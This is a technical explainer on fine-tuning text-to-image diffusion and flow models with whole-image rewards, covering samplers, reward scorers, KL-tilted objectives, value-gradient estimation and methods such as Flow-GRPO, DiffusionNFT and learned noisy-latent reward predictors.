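# Fine-tuning diffusion image generators with whole-image rewards

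## How image generators denoise, and what a whole-image reward measures

Text-to-image diffusion and flow models start from an array of random numbers, called noise, and pass it repeatedly through a neural network. Each pass removes some of the noise until a finished image remains. Developers first train such a model on a very large collection of captioned images, a stage called pretraining. A pretrained model can produce convincing pictures and still get particular things wrong. It may draw three giraffes when the prompt specifies four, or garble the lettering on a shop sign.

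Reward fine-tuning is further training that aims to correct such faults. The model generates images, an automatic scorer gives each finished image a single number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that later images score higher. This is a form of reinforcement learning. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to raise one open model's accuracy from 63% to 95% on a test of object counts, colours and positions. Most of this literature deals with the difficulty that the reward arrives at the end of the process, while training has to change what the network does at each step.

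### What the network predicts

Most current generators work on latents rather than pixels. An encoder compresses an image into a latent, which is a smaller array, and a matching decoder turns a latent back into pixels. Reward training leaves the decoder frozen.

To train the generator, developers take the latent y of a real image and an array ε of Gaussian noise of the same size, and mix the two:

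z = (1 − σ)y + σε

The noise level σ runs from 0 (the clean latent) to 1 (pure noise). As σ rises, z moves in a straight line from the clean latent y to the noise ε, with velocity v = ε − y. The network receives z, σ and the prompt, and outputs an estimate of v. Training reduces the average squared difference between this estimate and the true ε − y over many images, noise samples and all noise levels. This method is called rectified flow, and *ConceptAttention* (2025) lists Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux among the models that use it. Older diffusion models mix image and noise in other proportions. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats rectified flow as a special case of the same construction, so describing only the straight-line case loses little generality.

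A velocity is hard to picture, but a line of algebra turns it into something that one can look at. Subtract σ times the velocity from the noisy latent, and the noise cancels:

z − σv = y

When the network's estimate replaces the true v, the left-hand side gives the clean-output prediction, which is the finished latent that the estimate implies at that noisy state.

Suppose a latent has only one coordinate, with y = 2 and ε = −1. At σ = 0.25 the mixture is z = 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25, and the velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. The clean-output prediction is 1.25 − 0.25 × (−3) = 2, which equals y. If the network predicted a velocity of −2.6 instead of −3, the clean-output prediction would be 1.9. The conversion multiplies any error in velocity by σ, so an error of 0.4 changes the prediction by 0.1 here and would change it by 0.36 at σ = 0.9.

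The network's predictions are never exact, because many images could have produced the same z. The squared-error loss pulls the network toward the average of all the velocities that fit z. Near σ = 1, almost any image fits, so the clean-output prediction decodes to a blur, while near σ = 0 it is close to the finished image. A scorer built for finished images is therefore useful only when the prediction resembles one.

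### From noise to picture

To generate an image, the sampler follows the line in reverse, starting from pure noise at σ = 1 and working down a schedule of noise levels. At each level it evaluates the network and moves z to z + (σ_next − σ)v. In the example, a step from 0.25 to 0.15 takes z from 1.25 to 1.55, the point on the straight line at σ = 0.15. A complete run from noise to finished image is called a rollout, and the finished image, or its latent, is called the endpoint. Liu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both ran their experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), a 2.5-billion-parameter model that takes 40 steps by default. Liu and colleagues used 10 steps to collect training images and 40 for evaluation.

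The sampler just described solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE) and contains no chance after the first draw: the same starting noise always gives the same picture. Some reward methods need chance at every step, because they work by making lucky steps more probable. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds fresh noise at each step along with a correction that offsets it. For a step of size h the update becomes

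z_next = z − hv − h(s²/2σ)ε̂ + s√h ξ

where ξ is the fresh noise and s sets its strength. The quantity ε̂ = z + (1 − σ)v is the network's implied estimate of the original noise (in the example, 1.25 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1, which is right). *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) uses the same decomposition, an ODE step plus a correction plus noise. Liu and colleagues chose the correction so that the distribution of z at every noise level matches that of the ODE. The match is exact only for infinitely small steps. In their side-by-side samples, 40-step ODE and SDE images looked the same, while 10 and 5 SDE steps brought colour drift and blurred detail. They trained on the 10-step images all the same, on the ground that the method only has to rank images against each other.

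Classifier-free guidance (CFG) runs the network twice at each step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. The sampler uses g·v_prompt + (1 − g)·v_no prompt, where g = 1 means no guidance. This doubles the computation, but Zheng and colleagues found that it raised SD3.5-M's score on GenEval, which tests counts, colours and positions, from 0.24 to 0.63. Readers comparing fine-tuning methods need to check whether each paper's baseline used CFG, because guidance would have provided much of any improvement from 0.24 without fine-tuning.

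LoRA adapters make the training practical by freezing the original weight matrices and training only a pair of thin matrices for each one, whose product is added to it. At rank 32, the setting in most of the experiments on SD3.5-M, a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix needs only 64,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Switching off the adapter restores the pretrained model.

A step-distilled model is a student trained to do in a few steps what its teacher does in many. The standard example here is Z-Image-Turbo, which the Z-Image Team at Alibaba (2025), in *Z-Image*, distilled from a 6-billion-parameter model and which needs eight network evaluations per image. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in the ByteDance-led paper *On-Policy Self-Distillation in Diffusion Models*, run the same model on what they describe as its native nine-step schedule. Alibaba's recipe already included reward training,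 so anyone who fine-tunes this model on a reward is not starting from a model fresh from pretraining. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) reduces Z-Image-Turbo to two steps and reports that dense text, secondary objects and complex scenes become less reliable than in the eight-step version.

### Where the number comes from

The largest group of scorers is neural networks trained on human choices. PickScore was trained on a large set of comparisons in which people saw two images made from the same prompt and picked one, and the trained model can score any single image. HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 (HPS stands for Human Preference Score) and ImageReward were trained in the same general way. Diffusion-DPO instead trains the generator directly on such pairs, so it doesn't need a numerical score for either image.

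CLIPScore uses CLIP, a network that places images and captions in a common space, and measures only how close the image lies to its prompt in that space. The aesthetic score applies a linear formula to CLIP's representation of the image and does not use the prompt. DeQA, which builds on a multimodal language model, rates distortions, damaged texture and similar low-level faults.

Other rewards use rule-based checks. GenEval runs an object detector over the image and compares the detected objects with the prompt. For counting prompts, Liu and colleagues set the training reward to 1 − |N_found − N_asked|/N_asked, so an image with three giraffes scores 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. For colours and positions, they give part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is also right. Their text-rendering reward applies optical character recognition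 (OCR) to the image and counts the edits needed to turn the recognised string into the requested one. A sign that reads BAKEY instead of BAKERY needs one edit in six characters, so it scores 0.83.

The table gives SD3.5-M's starting score on each scale. The HPSv3 and DeQA values are from Zhou and colleagues, and the others are from Zheng and colleagues.

| Scorer | What the number reflects | Usable gradient | SD3.5-M without CFG | SD3.5-M with CFG |
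|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | human choices between images | yes | 20.51 | 22.34 |
| HPSv2.1 | human choices between images | yes | 0.204 | 0.279 |
| HPSv3 | human choices between images | yes | −6.47 | 2.69 |
| ImageReward | human preference, including match to prompt | yes | −0.58 | 0.85 |
| CLIPScore | closeness of image and prompt | yes | 0.237 | 0.285 |
| Aesthetic | visual appeal | yes | 5.13 | 5.36 |
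| DeQA | absence of distortion | yes | 3.30 | 4.04 |
| GenEval | objects, counts, colours, positions | no | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| OCR accuracy | correct lettering | no | 0.12 | 0.59 |

The gradient column matters for the choice of method. A differentiable reward gives both a score and the direction in which to change the image to raise it. Zhou and colleagues computed such gradients through all seven neural scorers listed. GenEval and OCR accuracy are black-box rewards. A detector's count or an edit distance changes in whole units, so a tiny change to the pixels usually leaves it unchanged and provides no useful gradient.

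Scores on different scales can't be compared directly, and scores on the same scale depend on the prompts. Liu and colleagues measured the PickScore of SD3.5-M before fine-tuning as 21.72 on their own test prompts and 22.34 on DrawBench, a standard prompt set. For this reason, most training methods compare an image only with other images from the same prompt. GenEval also leaves little room to tell good methods apart, because the best scores are already near the maximum. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.97 as the best score among the methods it compares on final performance, and Zheng and colleagues report 0.98 for theirs.

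Each scorer also leaves out some aspects of an image. GenEval does not measure visual quality. Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on it twice, once with a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model and once without. Both versions reached 0.95 on GenEval, but the DeQA score fell from 4.07 before training to 4.01 with the penalty and 2.77 without it. The OCR reward does not measure visual quality either. When the model was trained on that reward, accuracy was 0.92 with the penalty and 0.93 without it, while DeQA was 4.06 with the penalty and 3.66 without it.

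Preference models measure appearance, but they measure content only loosely. In an evaluation by Zheng and colleagues, the Flow-GRPO model with the highest PickScore scored 23.50, against 22.34 for guided SD3.5-M, but its GenEval score was lower, at 0.54 against 0.63. CLIPScore seems to be barely sensitive to lettering. In the same comparison, the older model SD-XL and guided SD3.5-M differ by 0.002 on CLIPScore, while their OCR accuracies are 0.14 and 0.59. The two measures use different prompts, so this is only a hint. An attractive picture of the wrong subject can also get a very high aesthetic score.

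A scorer that rates one image at a time cannot measure variety. In the PickScore runs of Liu and colleagues, the version without the drift penalty scored slightly higher (23.41 against 23.31), but different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures in a single style. Nothing in the table tests whether a scene is physically possible, either. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, argue more broadly that current evaluations overrate progress because they favour perceptual quality over structural and causal correctness. Such gaps make reward hacking possible, in which the score rises because of flaws in the scorer and not because the images improve.

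### One number for ten to forty predictions

In pretraining, the network has a target at every noise level because the noise was added to a known clean latent. Reward training has no such targets. Suppose a ten-step rollout of the giraffe prompt ends in three giraffes and a reward of 0.75. An early prediction may have merged two animals while the other nine predictions were excellent, or the layout may have been sound until a late step smeared one animal into the background. The reward is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to determine which prediction was at fault or what that prediction should have been, which would take a whole latent's worth of numbers to specify.

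The predictions also depend on one another, because each step starts from the result of the one before. A change at step two therefore alters the input to the next eight steps. All the steps also share one set of weights, so an update meant for one noisy state can shift the predictions at many others, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

A differentiable reward helps only in part, because its gradient applies to the finished image. In principle, the gradient can be backpropagated through every denoising step, but Zheng and colleagues note that memory use and exploding gradients limit this approach to the last, low-noise steps. Fine-tuning also usually aims to raise the reward rather than maximize it. In theory, many of the methods target the reward-tilted distribution, which is the pretrained model's distribution reweighted toward high-scoring images.

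The methods differ in how they deal with all this, but nearly all of them run the same loop.

1. Generate. A copy of the model, the rollout policy, makes a batch of images and stays fixed while the batch is in use. On SD3.5-M, Zheng and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both take 48 prompts and make 24 images for each.
2. Score. The decoder turns each endpoint into pixels and the scorer returns a number. Many methods then subtract the mean reward of the images from the same prompt and divide by a standard deviation, which gives the group-relative advantage.
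3. Build a training signal. This step converts the scores into something that applies at intermediate noise levels, and it is where the methods part company. Flow-GRPO raises the probability of the random steps that led to above-average images. DiffusionNFT adds new noise to the finished images and goes back to a version of the pretraining loss, with the reward as a weight. Other methods use the reward's gradient to move the clean-output prediction itself.
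4. Update. An optimiser changes the trainable weights, which in most of these experiments are the LoRA adapters.
5. Refresh the reference copies. The rollout policy moves to the new weights, either completely or only part of the way, as an exponential moving average (EMA): θ_old ← ηθ_old + (1 − η)θ. With η = 0.5 it covers half the distance. Some methods keep a second copy, the pretrained reference, which stays as it was before reward training began.

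Zhou and colleagues repeat this loop 100 times when training on a single reward, while the Flow-GRPO model for GenEval took more than 5,000 rounds. At 1,152 images a round, even the shorter run produces 115,200 images. Each image takes ten steps, so the run yields 115,200 rewards for 1,152,000 predictions.

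## What the final reward implies for each denoising step

In principle, a reward for the finished image determines what the network should predict at every noise level, given a choice of how far the model may move from the pretrained reference. A model that only maximized the reward would learn to produce the single highest-scoring image for each prompt, even if that image's score was too high. Most methods therefore subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the reference.

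### The penalized objective

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages log(p_θ(y)/p_ref(y)) over the images y that the fine-tuned model generates, where p_θ and p_ref are the probabilities under the fine-tuned model and the reference. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Fine-tuning then maximizes

E[r(y)] − α · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

where r(y) is the reward and α sets the price of drifting. The best possible distribution has a simple form, the reward-tilted distribution:

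p\*(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/α) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives α log Z − α · KL(p_θ ‖ p\*). The first term is the same for every fine-tuned model, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when p_θ equals p\*, so p\* maximizes the objective.

Suppose the reference produces only two pictures for the four-giraffe prompt, equally often, and they score 0.75 and 1. With α = 1, the tilted distribution gives the correct picture a probability of 56%. That rises to 73% with α = 0.25 and to over 99% with α = 0.05. A picture that the reference never produces still has probability zero after tilting, so the ideal result only changes how often the model makes pictures it could already make.

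*Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (Ou, Si and colleagues, 2026) seeks the same optimum by minimizing the variance of log(p_ref · exp(r/α)/p_θ) instead of the KL divergence. In the giraffe example with α = 0.25, this logarithm equals 3.62 for both pictures once the model has reached the 27/73 split, so its variance is zero. The paper proves that the tilted distribution minimizes this variance, and that the gradient equals the KL gradient when the samples come from the current model. The two methods can therefore differ only when the samples come from an older copy of the model, or through other implementation choices.

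Ou and colleagues tested two versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 as the reward. The better one scored 0.282, against 0.268 for a GRPO baseline and 0.237 before training. However, it had the lowest diversity (0.29 on the DreamSim measure, against 0.32 for GRPO and 0.44 before training). Ou and colleagues acknowledge that both methods are prone to reward hacking.

### From the finished image to a noisy state

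To find the target at noise level σ, imagine a large collection of images from the tilted distribution and add noise to them in the usual way, z = (1 − σ)y + σε. Go, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment*, carry out this calculation for α = 1. With α kept general, the density of noisy latents is the reference density times exp(V(z)/α)/Z, where

V(z) = α · log E[exp(r(y)/α) | z]

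V is the value function. The average runs over all clean latents that could have produced z, weighted by how plausible each is under the reference. The exponential makes high-scoring outcomes count for more than they would in an ordinary average.

The score of a distribution (no relation to a reward model's score) is the gradient of its log density with respect to z. It points toward more probable latents. Taking logs and differentiating removes Z and leaves a short formula:

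ideal score = reference score + ∇V(z)/α

A flow model outputs a velocity, which can be converted exactly to and from the score and the clean-output prediction. The clean-output prediction equals (z + σ² · score)/(1 − σ). The ideal clean-output prediction is therefore the reference's prediction plus σ²/(1 − σ) · ∇V/α, and the ideal velocity is the reference velocity minus σ/(1 − σ) · ∇V/α.

A one-dimensional case shows the sizes involved. Let the clean data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, let the reward be r(y) = y, and set α = 1. Tilting moves the mean to 1 and leaves the variance alone. Given z, the clean value y has mean (1 − σ)z/D and variance σ²/D, where D = (1 − σ)² + σ². The value function is the mean plus half the variance, so its slope is (1 − σ)/D, and the clean-output prediction has to rise by

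σ²/D = σ²/((1 − σ)² + σ²)

This is 0.13 at σ = 0.28, 0.50 at σ = 0.5 and 0.99 at σ = 0.9. At high noise, z contains almost no information about y, so the network must supply nearly the whole shift. At low noise, z is close to its final value and already contains most of the shift, provided the earlier steps were shifted correctly. The change in velocity varies less across the same three noise levels, at −0.47, −1.00 and −1.10. A small change in the clean-output prediction can therefore still require a sizeable change in the network's output.

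### Why nobody can compute the gradient exactly

The example works because both the data and the reward have convenient formulas. For real images, V(z) is an average over every finished picture compatible with a noisy latent, with no known formula. Sampling can estimate it, but each sample requires running the rest of the denoising process, and a small α gives rare successes most of the weight. Suppose that one continuation in a hundred scores 1, the rest score 0.75, and α = 0.05. The rare success then contributes 60% of the average, but 24 sampled continuations would include no such success almost four times out of five. Training also needs the gradient of this average, which has one component for every coordinate of the latent.

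One shortcut is to compute the reward of the clean-output prediction and differentiate it with respect to z. This gives exactly the right slope in the linear example, but it can fail for other rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 if y exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, with σ = 0.5 and z = 0. The clean-output prediction is 0, so its reward is 0. A small change in z doesn't change that reward, so the shortcut gives no gradient. But y has a standard deviation of 0.71 at this point, which gives it about an 8% chance of exceeding 1, and raising z increases that chance. The true value function has a slope of 0.31, and the ideal clean-output prediction is 0.16 instead of 0.

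GenEval and OCR accuracy change in jumps, like this threshold. Smooth scorers have a milder version of the problem, because the reward of an average image differs from the average reward of the images being averaged, a difference called the Jensen gap. If a giraffe could still end up on the left or the right, the prediction may show two faint giraffes, and the scorer will score that blur instead of either possible picture. The gap disappears as σ approaches zero and only one picture remains possible.

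Most methods also simplify V by following the plain expected reward, without the exponential, and adding the KL penalty separately at each step (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Score Matching*). The update then ignores how an early step affects later KL penalties. In the threshold example, the plain average has a slope of 0.21 instead of 0.31, so the correction would be a third too small. Go and colleagues show that the two versions agree to leading order when the reward is small relative to α, and that the next term depends on how much the reward still varies given z. Lee and colleagues leave open when the difference matters in practice.

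### Bias at high noise, random error at low noise

Methods that use the reward's gradient at the clean-output prediction get a fairly steady signal from few samples, but the signal has a systematic error that more samples do not remove. At high noise, the prediction is blurry, and the gradient only gives a direction for improving that blurry image. Some methods reduce the problem slightly by taking one more denoising step before they score the prediction. *VaLoP* (Kim, 2026), which guides sampling without fine-tuning, also evaluates the value one step ahead, where there is less uncertainty, and propagates its gradient back to the current state. Other methods add a small network to learn the missing part of the gradient, but Lee and colleagues examined two of them and found that the networks' outputs were negligible.

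The alternative needs no gradient from the scorer. At a random denoising step, the sampler adds noise ξ, completes the rollout and gets a reward. The method then averages the reward times ξ over many rollouts. If noise in some direction tends to lead to better pictures, the average points in that direction. For example, if the final reward is 0.6 + 0.2ξ for a one-dimensional standard normal ξ, the average is 0.2, which is the slope. With complete rollouts, this estimate of the plain expected reward's gradient has no systematic error, even when the scorer is an object detector.

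The estimate has a large random error. In the example, a single product has a standard deviation of 0.66, more than three times the slope it estimates. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.6 first cuts the standard deviation to 0.28 without changing the average. Group-relative advantages include the same subtraction.

The random error also grows toward the end of denoising. To turn the product into a correction of the score, the method has to account for Ω, the distance that one unit of score moves the next latent. Lee and colleagues give the variance as roughly (c/(αΩ))²/K, where c is the size of the injected noise and K is the number of continuations from the same state. Ω is small relative to c at low noise levels, so a fixed K gives worse estimates there.

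Lee and colleagues checked this pattern in a two-dimensional toy problem where they could calculate the exact answer. Scoring a prediction one step ahead was badly biased at high noise, and complete rollouts needed many more samples. With a limited budget, stopping a rollout early and scoring the clean-output prediction could be more accurate than using the least biased estimate, because the prediction averages over some of the remaining randomness. The toy problem can't show how large these effects are for images, but it separates bias from sampling error, which a training curve on a real model cannot do.

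### One loss behind many methods

Since all these methods estimate the same correction, Lee and colleagues could rewrite a large part of the literature as a single regression. In the notation used here, the loss at a noisy state is

C₁ · ( ‖s_θ − (s_ref + G)‖² + C₂ · ‖s_θ − s_old‖² )

Here s_θ is the score implied by the network being trained, and G is the method's estimate of ∇V/α, often multiplied by a weight that depends on the noise level. The weights C₁ and C₂ may also depend on the noise level.

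In the loss, the s_ref term pulls the network toward the pretrained reference plus the estimated correction, and the s_old term pulls it toward the copy that generated the current batch. The s_old term has no effect on the first update after a batch, because the network and that copy are still identical. Many methods drop this term by setting its coefficient, C₂, to zero. In the GRPO family, C₂ is proportional to the reward, so for an image with a negative advantage the term pushes the network away from the old copy, unless clipping removes the term.

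| Estimate of the value gradient | Methods | Works with a black-box reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient at the clean-output prediction | ReFL, VGG-Flow | no | bias at high noise |
| The same, one denoising step later | SQDF, Residual ∇-DB | no | bias at high noise |
| Reward gradient carried back from the finished image | DRaFT, Adjoint Matching | no | memory and computation |
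| Reward multiplied by injected noise | DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO, TempFlow-GRPO | yes | random error, worst at low noise |

VGG-Flow and Residual ∇-DB match the common loss exactly only after removing auxiliary parts, including the correction networks with negligible output. The framework does not cover preference-pair methods such as Diffusion-DPO. Lee and colleagues regard DiffusionNFT's reward-weighted regression as closely connected to their common loss but not exactly reducible to it. The common loss uses the reward to set the target, by adding a vector to the reference score, while DiffusionNFT uses it only to set how heavily each finished image counts.

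The common form also explains why the two kinds of method weight the denoising steps differently. Gradient-based methods tend to give high-noise steps little weight, while the improved versions of sampling-based methods give low-noise steps little weight, because those are the steps where their respective estimates are poor. This is a drawback for gradient-based methods, since high-noise steps determine the layout and content of the picture. Lee and colleagues suggest that earlier papers overlooked this drawback because they mostly evaluated on aesthetic rewards or on prompts that required little content. When Lee's group trained the same methods on HPSv2.1 with GenEval's prompts, performance dropped sharply.

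One remedy was to take the reward gradient at the finished image, apply it at the intermediate states, and restore the weight of the high-noise steps. Rewards then rose much faster on both SD3.5-M and Stable Diffusion 1.5. This gradient is still a substitute for the exact one, because it leaves out how the intermediate latent affects the finished image.

For the sampling-based group, they redistributed the computation of TempFlow-GRPO, a relative of Flow-GRPO that starts several continuations from one noisy state. The best distribution depended on the reward. With the aesthetic score, extra continuations at low noise helped, except at one step whose estimate remained so poor that they dropped it. On GenEval, they concentrated the continuations at high noise, where the image's objects are determined. That version reached 0.97 with an estimated fifth of the training compute reported for TempFlow-GRPO.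 The saving is approximate because they read TempFlow-GRPO's curve off a published chart instead of rerunning the method. They also had no measurements of how far the TempFlow-GRPO model had drifted, so the comparison covers only score and compute.

### Learning to read the reward from a noisy latent

A third approach trains a network to predict the final reward from the noisy latent z. The training takes some computation upfront, but each estimate then needs neither a completed rollout nor a decoded image. However, the best scorers were trained on very large collections of clean images, and repeating that training on noisy latents for every generator would take a lot of computation.

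Go and colleagues avoid this by joining two existing networks. The first part of a frozen image generator reads the noisy latent, since it was already trained on noisy inputs. The last part of a pretrained reward model predicts the reward, and a small layer connects the two. To choose where to cut the networks, they try many pairs of layers. For each pair, they fit a linear map from the generator's features on a noisy latent to the reward model's features on the clean image, and they keep the pair with the smallest error. They then briefly train the connecting layer and the reward model's part to predict the clean image's reward from its noisy latent.

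This step uses a squared-error loss, which is minimized by the plain expected reward given z. Go and colleagues chose it over the exponentially averaged version because training was more stable. The images need no human labels, and the whole procedure takes about 10 GPU-hours per reward model for SD3.5-M at 512 × 512 pixels.

The scorers keep much of their accuracy after the transfer. On the HPDv2 benchmark, the original HPSv3 picks the image that people preferred 85.5% of the time. When it is attached to SD3.5-M, its accuracy is 84.5% at σ = 0.5, 80.9% at σ = 0.75 and 75.7% at σ = 0.9. Guessing would give 50%. The decline at high noise is not necessarily a fault, because a latent that could still become many different pictures does not determine which of two images people would prefer.

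*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (Feng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the generator intact and adds 32 learned vectors, called registers. At each layer, the registers read the generator's internal features without changing them, so the generator produces the same images as before. Small output networks turn the registers into reward predictions. The predictor is trained on pairs of images with the same noise added to both, and it learns to rank them as a clean-image scorer would.

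At σ = 0.8, the registers agreed with human choices on an average of 68.3% of pairs across four benchmarks, compared with 66.5% for the best earlier predictor on noisy latents. HPSv3 reached 74.8% on the clean images. On HPDv2 alone, the registers scored 78.1%, similar to Go and colleagues' results at nearby noise levels, although the generators differ.

Ranking accuracy is only indirect evidence that a predictor will work for fine-tuning. Both groups tested their predictors on finished images with noise added, while fine-tuning uses states from the model's own rollouts. A predictor could also rank two images correctly but have a misleading gradient.

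Feng and colleagues rely on the gradient alone. Ranking fixes which of two latents is better but gives no meaningful scale, so ∇V/α has no known length. They rescale the gradient to a standard length and set the size of the correction by hand. At each state that the current model visits, the training target for the next latent is

reference's next latent + κ · (size of the reference's step) · (direction of the predicted reward gradient)

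The compared runs use a κ of 0.2 or 0.4. The direction comes from an estimate of the value function, but the length does not follow the ideal formula, so this target no longer corresponds to a tilted distribution with a chosen α.

The method still trains well. On SD3-Medium, the predecessor of SD3.5-M, it raised HPSv3 from 8.55 to 11.57, while Flow-GRPO reached 10.26. Two image-quality measures not used in the training reward also rose slightly. On the larger FLUX.1-dev, it scored only slightly higher than Flow-GRPO (12.38 against 12.06), and Flow-GRPO did better on both quality measures. The advantage in compute was clearer, since Feng and colleagues needed 14 to 33 times fewer GPU-hours to match Flow-GRPO's HPSv3 score.

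Go and colleagues instead used their predictor in existing methods. They stopped each rollout at an intermediate noise level and replaced the final reward with the predicted one. All the runs below start from SD3.5-M and use HPSv2 and a CLIP model as training rewards.

| Method | GPU-hours | HPSv2 | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT | 191.5 | 0.347 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| DiffusionNFT with value predictor | 84.7 | 0.347 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
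| DRaFT, last step only | 128.1 | 0.308 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| DRaFT, last step only, with value predictor | 94.8 | 0.348 | 1.47 | 0.69 |
| DRaFT, last three steps | 128.0 | 0.329 | 1.36 | 0.66 |
| DRaFT, last three steps, with value predictor | 100.3 | 0.347 | 1.47 | 0.71 |

For DiffusionNFT, the predictor cut computation by more than half and left the scores almost unchanged. The saving would still be large after adding another 20 GPU-hours to build two predictors. DRaFT also improved in quality, especially in the version that had trained only the last denoising step. This fits the analysis of bias and variance, since DRaFT already had accurate gradients at low noise but no signal at high noise, where the predictor supplied one.

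Neither group trained a predictor for GenEval or OCR accuracy. Stitching requires a neural scorer that can be cut between layers, so it can't be used with a set of counting rules. Registers need only a ranking of finished images, so they could in principle learn from such rules, but Feng and colleagues used only preference models. The methods tested so far on black-box rewards all work directly from the sampled scores.

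## Crediting the sampled denoising steps

Policy-gradient methods treat each random denoising step as an action, which lets them work directly from the sampled scores. The state consists of the noisy latent, its noise level and the prompt. The action is the next latent, which the sampler draws from a Gaussian distribution whose centre depends on the network's output. The reward comes after the last action, and the training update uses it to raise or lower the probability of every action in the rollout.

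*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced this scheme for diffusion models as DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization). One version multiplies the reward by the gradient of each step's log-probability, and allows only one update per batch because the images have to come from the current model. The other version also weights each step by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled, which permits several updates on the same batch. It clips this ratio to keep the model from moving too far. *DPOK* (2023), from the same month, added a KL penalty toward the pretrained model. The KL divergence between the distributions of finished images is hard to compute directly, but the paper shows that it is at most the sum of the KL divergences at the individual steps, so training can penalize that sum instead.

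### How Flow-GRPO turns a score into an update

Liu and colleagues applied the idea to flow models and combined it with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method from language-model training that compares several outputs for the same prompt.

The steps of the deterministic ODE sampler have no probabilities for training to raise, so Liu and colleagues generate the training images with the SDE sampler. The SDE adds noise, which spreads the latents out and changes their density p at the rate (s²/2)∇²p. It also adds a correction that pushes each latent toward denser regions with velocity (s²/2)∇log p, which changes the density at the rate −(s²/2)∇²p. The two effects cancel, so the SDE has the same distribution as the ODE at each noise level (the same marginals). Improvements made under the SDE sampler should therefore carry over to the ODE sampler.

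The strength of the noise is s = a√(σ/(1 − σ)), with a = 0.7. Take the one-coordinate latent z = 1.25 at σ = 0.25, with a velocity of −3, and a step down to σ = 0.15. The next latent has a mean of 1.58 and a standard deviation of 0.13. If the random draw ξ is 1, the sampler lands at 1.71. The log-probability of landing there is

−(1.71 − m)² / (2 × 0.13²) + constant

where m is the mean. Moving m toward 1.71 makes the same step more likely next time. Training moves m in that direction if the finished image was better than average and in the opposite direction if it was worse, by changing the velocity that the network predicts.

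To decide what counts as better than average, the method generates a group of images for each prompt (24 in these experiments) and computes group-relative advantages. Suppose a group of four images scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the worst image has an advantage of (0.2 − 0.5)/0.224 = −1.34. Every step of a rollout receives the advantage of its finished image:

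| Image | Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Steps 3 to 9 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.8 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

Once the first update has changed the weights, the batch no longer comes from the current model. The method corrects for this with a probability ratio for each step:

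ρ = p_θ(z_next | z) / p_old(z_next | z)

The denominator belongs to the rollout policy that made the images. In the example, shifting the mean from 1.58 toward 1.71 by a tenth of a standard deviation gives a ratio of 1.10. The objective for a step with advantage A is

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · A )

Clipping replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − δ to 1 + δ with the nearest limit. With δ = 0.05, a step stops contributing to the update once its ratio rises above 1.05 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.95 if the advantage is negative.

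A KL penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained reference. Both models give Gaussian steps with the same variance, so the divergence at one step is ‖m_θ − m_ref‖²/(2s²h), where h is the step size. Liu and colleagues weight the penalty by 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and by 0.01 for PickScore.

In tests without the KL penalty, cutting the training rollouts from 40 steps to 10 made training more than four times faster on all three rewards and left the final reward unchanged. Going down to 5 steps brought no consistent gain and sometimes slowed training. In the text-rendering task, a noise level of a = 0.1 gave too little variety to learn from quickly, and raising a from 0.7 to 1.0 brought no further benefit. Even larger values damaged the images so badly that all rewards fell to zero and training failed.

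SD3.5-M's GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%, with the largest improvements in positioning objects (24% to 99%), counting them (50% to 95%) and giving each its own colour (52% to 86%). Text-rendering accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. These runs were long and used 24 A800 GPUs. *TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the GenEval run took 5,600 training steps and had reached only 88% accuracy after 3,800.

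Some of the improvement extends beyond the training prompts. Training on 60 kinds of object raised the model's accuracy on 20 other kinds from 64% to 90%, and training with two to four objects raised its accuracy on prompts for five or six from 13% to 48%. Flow-GRPO also did better than several alternatives with the same group size, including fine-tuning on the best image of each group and training on pairs of the best and worst images.

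*DanceGRPO* (2025), which appeared in the same month, applies GRPO more widely, to older diffusion models as well as rectified flows, and to text-to-video and image-to-video generation as well as still images. It also selects which denoising steps to train on and how to initialize the noise. The paper reports gains of up to 181% over baselines on measures that include HPSv2.1, CLIPScore and GenEval. Percentage gains on learned scorers are hard to interpret because they depend on where the scale has its zero.

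### The cost of equal credit

The table of advantages shows the main weakness of this approach. Image D may contain a step that smeared a giraffe's legs, and training makes that step more likely along with the others. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *DiffusionART* that each step moves along its own random noise, by an amount that depends on a reward the step only partly determined.

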